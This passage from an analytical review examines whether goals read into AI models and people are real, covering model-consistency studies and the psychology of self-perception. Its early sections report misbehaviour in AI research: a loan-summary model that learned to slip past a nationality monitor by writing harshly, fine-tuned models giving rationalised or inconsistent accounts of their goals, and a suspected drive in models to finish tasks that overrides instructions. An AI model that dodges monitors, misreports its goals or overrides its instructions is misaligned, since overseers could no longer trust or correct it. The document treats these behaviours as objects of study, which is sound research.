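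Graham and colleagues tried four other measures of inconsistency, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree, on three families of models. On the hardest exam questions, the largest model in each family was less inconsistent than the smallest by all four measures.

This is a good reason not to treat error-incoherence as a measure of a model's inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues do say that the measure is relative, and that a model can make fewer errors and still score higher on it. They ask what kind of errors remain, which is a fair question if the worry is a model steadily pursuing the wrong goal. Graham and colleagues also overstate the claim they criticise when they report that coherence gets worse with size.

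This objection is weaker against the finding about long reasoning. Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same questions. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence, and because both were about equally accurate, the higher score means more scatter.

Even a consistent error may have nothing to do with goals. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time probably has the chemistry wrong.

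### Asking the same question twenty times

Graham and colleagues' own test tries to exclude ambiguity and indifference. They wrote 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. One was from someone who had drunk four beers and wanted to drive home, and another was about what the model would do if it could copy itself to servers outside its developers' control. The models could answer in their own words, so they could express uncertainty or indifference, and a model that did so every time counted as consistent.

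They asked each model each question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the answers into groups, putting two answers in different groups only if no single agent could sincerely stand behind both. If p is the share of answers in each group, the spread is

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

and e^H is the effective number of positions. A model that always takes the same position scores 1, one that splits 19 to 1 scores about 1.22, and an even split between two positions scores 2.

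Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, averaged about 1.06. The test can't easily distinguish a coherent model from one that has simply learned the expected answers. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that they often expected consistency on the same matters that developers train models to handle in a set way. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model is coherent, let alone that it has a goal. A high score is stronger evidence of incoherence, because the questions give a model few good reasons to contradict itself.

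High scores came from models that researchers had trained further on a narrow set of examples, often to study misbehaviour. One had learned to write code with security flaws. Earlier researchers had found that this training made the model behave badly in many unrelated ways, as if it had acquired bad goals. Its average spread was 0.89, or about 2.4 positions per question. When Graham and colleagues asked it twenty times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. GPT-4.1, the model it came from, took the same position every time.

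Researchers usually report how often such a model gives a harmful answer, but the same rate could come from a model that steadily pursues something harmful or from one that switches between incompatible characters.

Another model had learned many harmless facts that together fit the biography of Adolf Hitler. When asked who it was, it often answered as Hitler, and earlier researchers reported that it had adopted his persona. Graham and colleagues had the user ask "Who am I?" instead, and the model was just as likely to answer Hitler. A model that believed it was Hitler would have no reason to think the user was too. This model seems to bring up Hitler whatever the question, which the earlier questions about its own name and parents couldn't have shown.

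These models also gave unreliable accounts of their own goals. When Graham and colleagues asked the insecure-code model whether it had goals its developers hadn't intended, one answer was that it sought power and influence, and another was that it wanted to make the world a better place and sometimes had to break rules to do so. They call the second kind of answer rationalisation. They suspect that the original model's training towards harmless behaviour still has an effect, leading the model to give respectable reasons for its new behaviour.

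Some of the inconsistency may arise because training damaged the models' general abilities. The insecure-code model's score on a test of school mathematics fell by 16 percentage points, and the score of another model that had learned to cheat on its tasks fell by 20. But the Hitler model's score did not fall, and it was still inconsistent. Graham and colleagues restored consistency in the two models they tried by mixing ordinary examples into the training, so narrow training seems to be at least part of the cause.

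### Reflex or strategy

A model can consistently behave in a way that achieves some result without aiming at that result. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. An observer could check whether the dog whines in the same way when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it does, it has probably learned a reflex.

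Smith and colleagues describe a similar case in a language model. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't detect. The model may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or training may have left it with a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely in such a narrow setting. Either way, the monitor's penalties shaped the model during training. To test whether the finished model itself responds to the monitor, a researcher could tell it that the monitor now penalises harsh language and see whether its summaries change.

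A change in a model's behaviour may be hard to interpret, because an instruction can change the model's beliefs as well as its goals. Smith and colleagues give examples of prompts that seem to alter a model's beliefs, so a statement that looks like a lie may be honest. Researchers also often get models to deceive by putting them in a fictional scene, and it is unclear whether a model playing a liar intends to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues suspect that current language models may sometimes have no definite beliefs or goals.

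### A useless key

Both problems are smaller if the task is simple and the experimenters can see everything the model needs to know. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a language model a text map of a small maze and told it to reach a marked square one step at a time. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, chose the best step less often as the mazes got larger and had more walls.

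Those failures don't show that it had stopped trying, since the mazes were also harder. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) address this problem by measuring goal-directedness relative to an agent's abilities. According to Arghal and colleagues, Everitt's team found that goal-directedness in language models is measurably different from performance and carries over from one task to another. On such a measure, a model that can plan a route but doesn't follow it scores lower than a less capable model that makes full use of the abilities it has.

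Arghal and colleagues instead changed the maze without making it harder. They rotated it, reflected it, and swapped the start with the marked square, and found no significant difference in how well the model did. A model that merely favoured some direction or corner should have done worse after these changes. When they put a locked door in the way, so that the model had to fetch a key first, it reached the square in all 100 runs.

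Then they removed the door and left the key, which now did nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal steps were towards the key. In another maze, a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, and the model collected it in 67% of runs. This needn't count against the goal, because collecting the key didn't require a longer route. But the detours in the first maze suggest that the model has a slight tendency to move towards keys even when they don't help, perhaps because keys in games and stories usually matter.

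The claim that the model was trying to reach the square holds up fairly well under these tests, as did the claim that Gemini was trying to finish its maths. In both cases the goal was in the instructions, so the researchers could name it before they saw any behaviour, then change the situation in ways that could have proved them wrong. The survival drive, the exchange rates and the Hitler persona were all inferred from answers or actions in one narrow kind of situation, and each lost support when someone varied that situation. Goals that nobody wrote down are harder to test but may still exist. Palisade suspects that some models have a drive to finish tasks that sometimes overrides their instructions, which would be such a goal.

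Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. They found a rough map of the maze, with the approximate positions of the model and the marked square. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This helps separate goals from beliefs, because a step that is wrong in the real maze may be sensible in the maze as the model represents it. After the model had written out its reasoning, the map was less clear, but the researchers could read more information about the next move.

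However, a probe can find information that the model never uses. To check, a researcher could alter the encoded position of the marked square and see whether the model heads for the new position. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) found evidence of this kind in a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The model's internal representation of the board affected the moves it predicted.

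## Do people read goals into their own past behaviour?

Several lines of research suggest that people often explain their own behaviour much as an observer would, by looking at what they did and supplying a reason that fits. An observer may need an experiment to find out what someone wanted, whereas the person herself should be able to remember what she was thinking. If people do explain themselves this way, they might name a reason that played no part in the choice. They might also come to like something because they think they chose it, but that is a stronger claim and needs different evidence.

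### Dissonance and self-perception

In *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. They can't undo the act, so they may change the belief. He and James Carlsmith tested this in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). Students spent an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs. The experimenters then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next person that the tasks were enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, the students paid $1 later rated the tasks at 1.35 on average, those paid $20 at −0.05, and those who hadn't lied at −0.45. Festinger argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but that students who had lied for $1 had little excuse, so they reduced the conflict by deciding that the tasks weren't so bad.

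Daryl Bem thought the same result could occur without any discomfort. In *Self-Perception* (1967), he pointed out that an observer will believe a man who praises a task for $1, but will attribute the same praise to the money if the man was paid $20. Bem described the experiment to other students and asked them to guess the man's opinion, and their guesses followed the same pattern as the original ratings. He concluded that people infer their own attitudes from their behaviour and its circumstances, at least when their feelings are weak or unclear.

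The two theories make different predictions in some cases.

| | Dissonance | Self-perception |
|---|---|---|
| The act conflicts with a firm opinion | The opinion shifts | Little change, because the person already knows her opinion |
| The act goes slightly further than the opinion, in the same direction | Little change, because there is little conflict | The opinion shifts |
| The person blames her discomfort on something else | Little change | The opinion shifts as usual |

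In *Dissonance and the Pill* (1974), Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper found that students who freely wrote an essay against their own opinion changed their minds, but not if they had taken a dummy pill that they believed would make them tense. In *Dissonance and Self-Perception* (1977), Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper suggested that dissonance theory explains acts that conflict with a person's views, while self-perception theory explains acts that she finds acceptable. Both experiments were very small, averaging ten and eight people per condition, according to *When Replication Fails* by Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024).

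### Stockings and a shovel

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people explain their choices by citing a cause that seems plausible, and that an observer would often give the same explanation.

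Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the researchers could see such influences only by comparing many people, which no participant could do. A shopper might also be right that the right-hand pair looked finest to her, and wrong only about why. Johansson, Hall and colleagues point out in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005) that such studies show a discrepancy in a group but not in any particular person. About a quarter of the shoppers would have chosen the right-hand pair even if position had no effect, and nobody can tell which ones.

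Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux could identify the cause of one patient's choice, which they described in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat his epilepsy. The researchers showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which controls speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. From a row of pictures, the patient picked a chicken with his right hand and a shovel, which matched the snow, with his left. When they asked why he had picked the shovel, he said that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

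Gazzaniga described flashing the word "walk" to the right half of a patient's brain. The patient stood up to leave and, when asked where he was going, said he was going to get a Coke. He attributed a goal to his own behaviour, although the experimenters knew the instruction had caused it.

These answers show that a person can invent a goal fluently and apparently in good faith. They are poor evidence of how often people do so, because very few patients have had the operation. Also, the half of the brain that answered never received the relevant information, which someone with an intact brain might be able to report.

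### The wrong photograph

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that no experimental programme was continuing the work of Nisbett and Wilson's article, despite its fame. They offered their own method as a remedy. In their original experiment, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for their reasons. For three of the 15 pairs, he used a conjuring trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

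People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. When the researchers also counted swaps that people mentioned in later interviews, the total was no more than 26%. People were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked very different. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice "choice blindness". In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Lars Hall and colleagues reported that supermarket shoppers also missed most swaps of one jam or tea for another between tasting and explaining their choice.

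Judges who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found people's explanations equally confident, detailed and emotional whether or not the photograph had been swapped. Some explanations fitted only the new photograph, such as praise for a woman's dark hair when the original choice was blonde, so they can't have been the reasons for the choice. Others fitted only the original, such as praise for a smile when the person in the new photograph looked solemn, so some people were still reporting what they had liked. Many comments, such as those about a nose or a personality, could have applied to either face.

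Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people usually invent their reasons, even for choices they really made. The similarity between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped photographs would fit this, but a simpler account is that someone asked why she likes the photograph she is holding just describes whatever is attractive in it. She could do this for a swapped photograph and still remember her reasons correctly when there is no swap.

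People may also notice a swap and say nothing. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that the interviews had ruled this out, but *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) found that it happened often. In its first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which showed each of them the wrong one eight times. They mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers told them about the swaps and showed them all the pairs, they identified 84%. The ten people who had never mentioned a swap identified nearly seven of their eight on average. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment.

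The 84% may be too high, because a woman who has just learned about the swaps could look at a pair, remember which photograph she had to explain, see that she prefers the other, and work out what happened. But 30 of the 41 people brought up the swaps before the researchers told them anything. Their pupils also widened at swapped photographs that they didn't mention at the time, although they could have been reacting to something unexpected without consciously identifying it.

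The conditions differed from those of the original experiment. The computer showed each photograph for five seconds before anyone had to speak, and half of the photographs people had to explain were swapped. Someone holding a card she has just watched slide across a table has less reason to suspect an error than someone looking at a screen. The 2025 results therefore don't prove that most of Johansson's participants noticed the swap. But eight of the ten people who didn't mention the swap said they had knowingly made up reasons for the wrong photograph, so someone who gives reasons for a choice they didn't make isn't necessarily deceiving themselves.

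There is good evidence that people sometimes sincerely misread their own reasons. The patients, the stockings and the explanations that fit only a face the person hadn't chosen all support this, and each avoids some weakness of the others. But the evidence doesn't show how often it happens, because the choices were mostly trivial and the experimenters had hidden the true cause.

### Arguing for higher fees

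People can misread their reasons for acting without changing what they want. To show that people adjust their preferences to fit what they did, an experimenter has to measure the preferences too. The most common method follows Festinger and Carlsmith, but usually replaces the payments with a choice. Everyone writes an essay arguing against their own opinion. The experimenter tells some people to write it and reminds others that they can refuse.

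Both theories predict that people who felt they had a choice will change their opinions more. Festinger's explanation is that they have no excuse for what they wrote, while Bem's is that people can infer little about their own views from an essay they were ordered to write.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. They based it on a 1983 experiment that had ten students in each condition and found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. In nearly all the laboratories, students wrote in favour of raising their own tuition fees. A third group, reminded that they could refuse, suggested other policies for the university to consider.

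| Average ratings | For the policy, free to refuse | For the policy, told to write | Other policies, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to refuse (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since an earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| How conflicted they felt while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

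Writing in favour of the policy made students slightly less hostile to it, but being free to refuse made no difference. The lack of an effect of freedom is a problem for both theories, which predict one. Vaidis and colleagues think the students' feelings of conflict count against self-perception, which doesn't require any. But the students who felt most conflicted were the least favourable afterwards, which is hard to explain if they changed their minds to relieve the conflict. They may have been the students who most disliked the policy to begin with. Vaidis and colleagues also couldn't rule out the simpler possibility that students who spent a few minutes thinking of arguments for higher fees found some of them convincing.

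Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that students who were told to write still felt fairly free, with an average rating near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt responsible enough to change their minds too. Sleegers and colleagues replied that in nine earlier studies, people who were told to write had given even higher ratings, and the researchers had still claimed support for the theory. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer changed their opinions more. But students with strong opinions may resent the task and also be hard to persuade, so this doesn't show that feeling free caused the change.

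The replication makes the older experiments of this type hard to rely on, since nearly all of those Sleegers and colleagues list had fewer than 40 people per condition. They acknowledge that it doesn't refute dissonance theory in general.

### Two albums rated seven

Jack Brehm introduced another method in 1956. He asked women to rate household articles such as a toaster and a portable radio, let each woman choose one of two articles as a gift, and then asked her to rate them all again. When a woman had first rated the two articles about equally, her rating of the one she chose tended to rise and her rating of the one she rejected tended to fall. For more than fifty years, psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes what people like.

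M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the ratings would move apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman gives two albums 7 out of 10. Ratings are imprecise, so she probably likes one slightly more than the other. Call the true difference D, and suppose that across many such pairs it follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If she always chooses the album she truly likes more, the average difference between the chosen and the rejected album is

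average of |D| = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

When she rates the albums again, with fresh errors that are as likely to be high as low, the chosen album will score about 0.8 higher on average. The first ratings differed by 0, so she seems to have changed her mind to suit her choice. In fact, the choice has only revealed a preference that the first ratings missed. If she chooses the album she likes less a quarter of the time, whatever the size of the difference, the gap is

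0.75 × 0.80 − 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.40

An easy choice produces almost no such gap. If the true difference averages 3 instead of 0, she nearly always chooses the expected album, and the average difference between the chosen and rejected albums stays at 3.00. Dissonance theory also predicts more change after a hard choice than an easy one, so that pattern doesn't help distinguish the theory from the artefact. Izuma and Murayama (2013) confirmed this in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* by simulating people whose preferences never changed.

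Chen and Risen proposed a control in which people rate everything twice and only then choose. Their choice can't have affected ratings they had already given, so any apparent effect of choosing must be the artefact. In their first experiment, people who chose after the first rating and before the second showed no more change than this control group. In another experiment, which made the choice more important, they showed slightly more change than the control group (p = 0.06).

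Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that dealt with the problem and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). An earlier review of 18 studies using the traditional method found an effect of 0.61. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021), a later and larger review of experiments designed to avoid the artefact, also concluded that a real effect remains.

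### Choices that people only thought they had made

A choice can't reveal an existing preference if the person doesn't know what she is choosing between. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan had people rate holiday destinations and then asked them to choose between two at a time. Participants believed they were choosing subliminally between names flashed too briefly to read, but the screen showed only nonsense letters, for two milliseconds. The researchers then told them which destination they had supposedly chosen.

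People's ratings of these destinations went up, but not when a computer had openly made the choice for them. This fits Bem's theory well, because believing they had chosen a destination seems to have been enough to raise people's ratings of it. But Izuma and Murayama point out that the effect was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in one direction. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered experiment on decisions involving risk, in which merely making a choice had no detectable effect.

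Choice blindness allows a stronger test because it separates what people chose from what they think they chose. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then presented the rejected face as the one they had chosen. When participants chose between the same faces again, they were more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected. The free-choice artefact would have the opposite effect, because the first choice suggests that they liked the other face more.

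Weak preferences may create another artefact. *The right face at the wrong place* notes that the strength of a preference affects whether people notice a swap. The swaps people miss may therefore often involve faces they liked almost equally, and they might have chosen differently the next time even without a swap. To measure the effect of the swap, researchers have to compare missed swaps with unswapped pairs about which people felt equally unsure.

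Thomas Strandberg and colleagues reported longer-lasting changes in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). They secretly reversed some of the answers that 140 people had given to political questions. People corrected only about half of these changes. A week later, their opinions had still moved towards the false answers, and the shift was much larger among those the researchers had asked to argue for those answers. The researchers repeated the result with 232 people. But as with the tuition fees, people may have changed their minds because they thought of good arguments, rather than to be consistent with what they believed they had said.

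The evidence that people change their preferences to fit what they think they did is weaker than the evidence that they misread their reasons. Some effect probably exists, but it looks small once experimenters control for the artefacts, and they still disagree about what causes it. The evidence also mostly concerns ratings of faces, holidays or policies. None of these experiments asked people what they had been trying to achieve over several years, so they provide little direct evidence about the man who takes up joinery after looking back on his odd jobs. People can also keep their later choices consistent with earlier ones they remember without any change in what they like, as Ariely and colleagues suggested about prices.

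### The next request

If people infer what they care about from what they have done, a small act should make a larger one of the same kind more likely. In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked householders in California to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" on their front lawns. Some 17% of people who hadn't been approached before agreed, compared with 76% of those who had been asked two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Even a small request on a different subject, such as signing a petition about keeping California beautiful, raised the figure to nearly half.

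Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to a small request may come to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things. Salespeople call making a small request before a larger one "getting a foot in the door". Later studies found much smaller effects. When Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed the research in 1983, nearly half of the studies had found no effect or the opposite effect.

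A good deed can also seem to excuse people from doing another. In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001), Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found that people who had just had the chance to show they weren't prejudiced were more willing to favour a white or male candidate for a different job. Psychologists call this moral licensing. In 2015, Irene Blanken and colleagues reviewed 91 studies and put the average effect at 0.31 standard deviations, but published studies had found larger effects than unpublished ones. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott estimated in 2019 that the effect is much smaller after correcting for this.

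Both effects could be real, because people can interpret the same act in different ways. In *Goals as Excuses or Guides* (2005), Ayelet Fishbach and Ravi Dhar proposed that an act encourages more of the same if people see it as a sign of commitment to a goal, but lets them relax if they see it as progress towards one. In one of their experiments, dieters who had been led to think they were close to their ideal weight were more likely than other dieters to choose a chocolate bar over an apple. An experimenter therefore has to find out how people see the earlier act before making the next request. Otherwise he could explain either agreement or refusal by saying that they had read a goal into that act.

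## Can a goal read in afterwards become a real one?

Most experiments on self-perception look for small changes in people's ratings soon after a single choice. A 2022 essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) makes a much larger claim, suggesting that people acquire many of their lasting values by treating their past behaviour as the work of a coherent agent, then adopting the goals such an agent would have had. He calls this kind of goal a "Fictitious Imputed Adopted Telos", or FIAT (*telos* is Greek for an end or purpose). Coherence has no formal definition here, but it roughly means that a person's actions work together towards an end, with little waste or conflict.

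### From inborn tendencies to goals

The process has four steps.

1. Inborn tendencies produce behaviour. A baby turns away from pain, cries when hungry and looks at faces more than at scrambled faces, without having any goal in mind.
2. The person in effect asks what a coherent agent that behaved like this would be trying to achieve.
3. She adopts the answer as a goal and pursues it further than the original tendency would have taken her.
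4. Her new actions become part of her record, and she interprets the record again.

She may do the same with other people's behaviour. If a small girl reaches for a glass sculpture and her mother blocks her hand, the girl may conclude that the sculpture is precious and start to value it herself.

The hypothesis would help explain how people come to have goals that natural selection couldn't have given them directly. A newborn has no concept of death, so she can't want to avoid it. She can still have innate tendencies to avoid pain, and as she grows up she will also avoid illness, injury and being lost or trapped. tsvibt suggests that death is like an extreme version of all these things, so someone who looks for a purpose in avoiding them may arrive at the goal of staying alive.

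Another of his examples is the fear of snakes. Infants take a special interest in snakes but aren't clearly afraid of them, while perhaps 40% of adults say they are. On his account, a child notices that she pays attention to snakes, concludes that they matter to her, and guesses that they matter because they are dangerous. But he then asks why she wouldn't conclude that snakes are good to eat. Infants are also especially interested in human faces, but they don't usually grow up to see faces as threats. He wonders what the hypothesis would fail to explain.

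This problem is serious, and it resembles the one with Shah's utility function. If we can trace any adult value back to some childhood tendency by choosing a suitable interpretation, then finding such a story for the fear of snakes is no evidence that the story is true.

### Looking for a case that doesn't fit

One commenter on tsvibt's essay tried to make the hypothesis more testable by looking for someone who does something complicated that surprises even himself. He must not have seen others do it, and it must serve a goal he plausibly already had. Courtship almost qualifies, because someone courting for the first time has no past courtships of his own to interpret, but he may just be copying the people around him.

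The same commenter mentioned Christopher Thomas Knight, who went into the woods of Maine in 1986 and lived there alone for 27 years. Even Knight might have been continuing something from his past, such as a habit of keeping to himself. To rule this out, an observer would need to have written down, before he left, which goals his past behaviour suggested.

Another commenter offered a rival account, in which adopting a goal is a special case of how people make sense of anything. Suppose a child finds it natural to move from "you shouldn't do that to me" to "I shouldn't do that to you". Later she notices this pattern in her reasoning and turns it into a rule. The rule gains support because it also makes sense of her belief that lying and stealing are wrong, much as a scientific hypothesis gains support from the facts it explains. She has acquired a principle by reflecting on her earlier judgements,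 but the commenter thinks it would be contrived to say that she has adopted a goal.

The commenter who suggested courtship and Knight as tests also cited an earlier version of tsvibt's idea in Jeff Hawkins's book *On Intelligence* (2004). In this version, a person learns to predict her own behaviour, starting with her reflexes, and then often does what she predicts. She never has to ask what her behaviour was for. The commenter points out that prediction alone would leave her imitating her baby self, so some other process has to push her towards new behaviour.

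tsvibt also considers simpler mechanisms. People often carry on with a project because they have already put money or effort into it. They may be treating the investment as a sign that the project is worthwhile, or they may just have a tendency to finish what they start. He suggests that these explanations needn't compete, because evolution could have produced something like FIAT out of many narrow habits of this kind. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, since evidence for a narrow habit would then count as evidence for FIAT too.

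### Useful fictions

The psychologist Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that inventing reasons for past behaviour can be a useful way to decide what to want, although it seems a poor one. He uses "rationalisation" to mean constructing beliefs and desires that would have made a past action rational. People often then adopt these beliefs and desires. Bem's theory was about what people think their attitudes are, whereas Cushman thinks people acquire new ones.

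His argument starts from the fact that instincts, habits and social norms affect what people do, as well as beliefs and desires. Natural selection, rewards and cultural evolution have shaped these influences, so the resulting actions tend to be useful. But an instinct is only a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain situation. A person can't use it to plan for a different situation until she has turned it into something like a belief or a desire.

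Suppose an infant crawls to a high edge and pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous or wanting to avoid falling. If she then explains her action to herself by supposing that heights are dangerous, she is wrong about why she pulled back, though the belief itself is true. She can now use it where the instinct wouldn't have helped, such as when deciding where to leave a toy.

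Cushman also considers a person who wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen, and walks to the living room. She could make sense of this by deciding that she didn't want cookies after all, or that they are in the living room. Either way, she would add a second mistake to the first. If every action came from either good reasoning or error, rationalisation would only do harm, because people would learn nothing new from their well-reasoned actions and would learn only mistakes from the rest. It can help only when something else worth learning from has influenced the action.

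How often this happens is less clear. One of Cushman's examples is a taboo in Fiji against eating certain kinds of seafood during pregnancy. He says most mothers simply follow the norm, and that a mother who inferred that the seafood was dangerous could also decide not to give it to her baby or to sick people. In a commentary published with the article, Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer point out that most of the mothers researchers interviewed already believed the foods were risky, so they had no need to invent a reason.

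His tennis example is closer to FIAT. A player who habitually runs to the net after serving may tell herself that she was trying to exploit her opponent being off balance. If she adopts this as a goal, she can plan for it in future matches. Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach object that a habit that works already serves the goal the person formed it for, so she doesn't need to make one up. Cushman replies that reward can strengthen a habit even if the person never knew why it worked. Both kinds of habit exist, so the player may be inventing a goal or recovering one she had forgotten.

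### Choosing one interpretation among many

Neither account can work unless people have some way of choosing between interpretations. tsvibt leaves this open, quoting a remark by Sam Eisenstat that "interpretation needs a criterion". Cushman proposes that people do something close to Bayesian inference:

P(desires, beliefs | action) ∝ P(action | desires, beliefs) × P(desires, beliefs)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is how likely the action would be if the person had those desires and beliefs. The second is how plausible those desires and beliefs were before the person acted. Suppose a woman jumps back from a snake. Her jump would make sense if she believed that snakes bite, or that snakes shoot crossbows, but the second belief was never plausible, so she should conclude that snakes bite.

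This only partly answers tsvibt's question about food. A child might look at snakes just as much if they were good to eat as if they were dangerous, so the first factor can't distinguish between the two. If she has heard stories about poisonous snakes and never seen anyone eat one, she will settle on danger. But then her conclusion comes mostly from the stories, which might have frightened her even if she had never noticed herself looking at snakes.

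She also has to decide which of her actions to ignore. Someone who jumps back from a rubber snake shouldn't conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous. Cushman expects people to dismiss such an action as a mistake, but says researchers have yet to work out how to formalise the inference. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observers face the same difficulty when they don't know how rational an agent is.

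The philosopher David Velleman offers a different criterion. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he describes walking up Fifth Avenue and realising that you don't know what you are doing there. You stop until you remember. Velleman thinks this reveals a general desire to understand what we are doing. We can satisfy it by explaining our actions afterwards or by choosing actions we can already explain. On this view, the best interpretation of a person's past is partly the one that makes it easiest for her to understand what she does next. Once the man with ten years of odd jobs thinks of himself as a craftsman, for example, he can explain taking a joinery course more easily than taking an office job.

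Velleman used this idea to answer Dennett, who had compared the self to a fictional character in a story that a person tells about her life. In *The Self as Narrator* (2005), Velleman agreed that people make up the character but argued that they can make the story true by acting it out. If a woman says she is going for a walk, and goes partly because she said so, her story is accurate. What she says can help bring about her next walk, but it can't change why she went for a walk last week. Understanding oneself is also a weak guide to what is worth doing, because a man who thinks of himself as lazy can explain why he is still in bed even when he has good reason to get up.

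### When other people supply the goal

People interpret themselves with the help of others. The philosopher Victoria McGeer argued in *The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology* (2007) that when we attribute beliefs and desires to one another, we are partly setting standards for how to behave. For example, if a man tells his friends that he wants to give up smoking, they can hold him to it. If he then lights a cigarette, they can ask him why, and he may put it out. Because he and his friends treat his statement as a guide to his behaviour, it becomes a more accurate guide.

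Tadeusz Zawidzki develops this into a general theory in *Mindshaping* (2013). Mindshaping means changing people so that they fit a pattern, for instance by teaching them, setting an example or punishing them for breaking norms. Many psychologists think people can cooperate because they are good at working out what others believe and want. Zawidzki thinks this would often be too hard if people hadn't first shaped one another to think and act in similar ways. An attribution that was inaccurate at first can therefore become accurate later.

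In *Attribution versus Persuasion as a Means for Modifying Behavior* (1975), Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen found some evidence that people sometimes come to fit the way others describe them. For several days, teachers and others told one class of Chicago schoolchildren that they were tidy, and told another class that they ought to be. The children told they were tidy dropped less litter afterwards, and the difference was still there two weeks later. With only one class in each group, something else about the classes could explain part of the difference. The children may also have been enjoying the praise.

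Mindshaping can also help with choosing an interpretation. A child who stares at snakes doesn't have to consider every possible reason, because an adult will probably tell her that she is frightened of them. But mindshaping also makes FIAT harder to distinguish from ordinary teaching. If telling a child who never looked at snakes the same thing would have had the same effect, and the adult would have told her anyway, the first child's past behaviour contributed nothing.

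### When nobody is watching

Someone may act as if she has a value only because other people admire it. tsvibt suggests that this signalling could be distinguished from real adoption by what she does when nobody is watching. She should act on the value in public in either case. If she has adopted it, she should usually act on it in private too, but if she is only signalling, she has much less reason to. The test isn't decisive, because even if she is only signalling, she may worry about being caught or find it easier to keep up appearances if she never drops them.

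Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier think the evidence favours reputation. They cite experiments in which people were less likely to rationalise private actions than public ones. In their view, people later act on reasons they have made up because giving a reason commits the speaker to it. Someone who says she helped because she cares about the environment will lose other people's trust if she is then seen dumping rubbish in a river.

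However, adopting a goal is different from keeping it. Having an audience might make a person more likely to adopt a goal that she then pursues in private. Researchers could test this by having some people perform a small good deed in public and others perform it alone, then comparing how the two groups behave later, both with an audience and when they think nobody can see them. If the people who acted in public behave better only with an audience, that would support Altay and Mercier. If they also behave better alone, that would suggest that reputation led them to adopt a real goal.

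Rebecca Saxe and Daniel Nettle suggest that rationalising may be useful mostly because it makes people easier to understand. People have conflicting desires, so anyone looking for a single aim in their behaviour may be confused. Someone who settles on one explanation of what she does can make a better partner, even if the explanation was wrong about the past.

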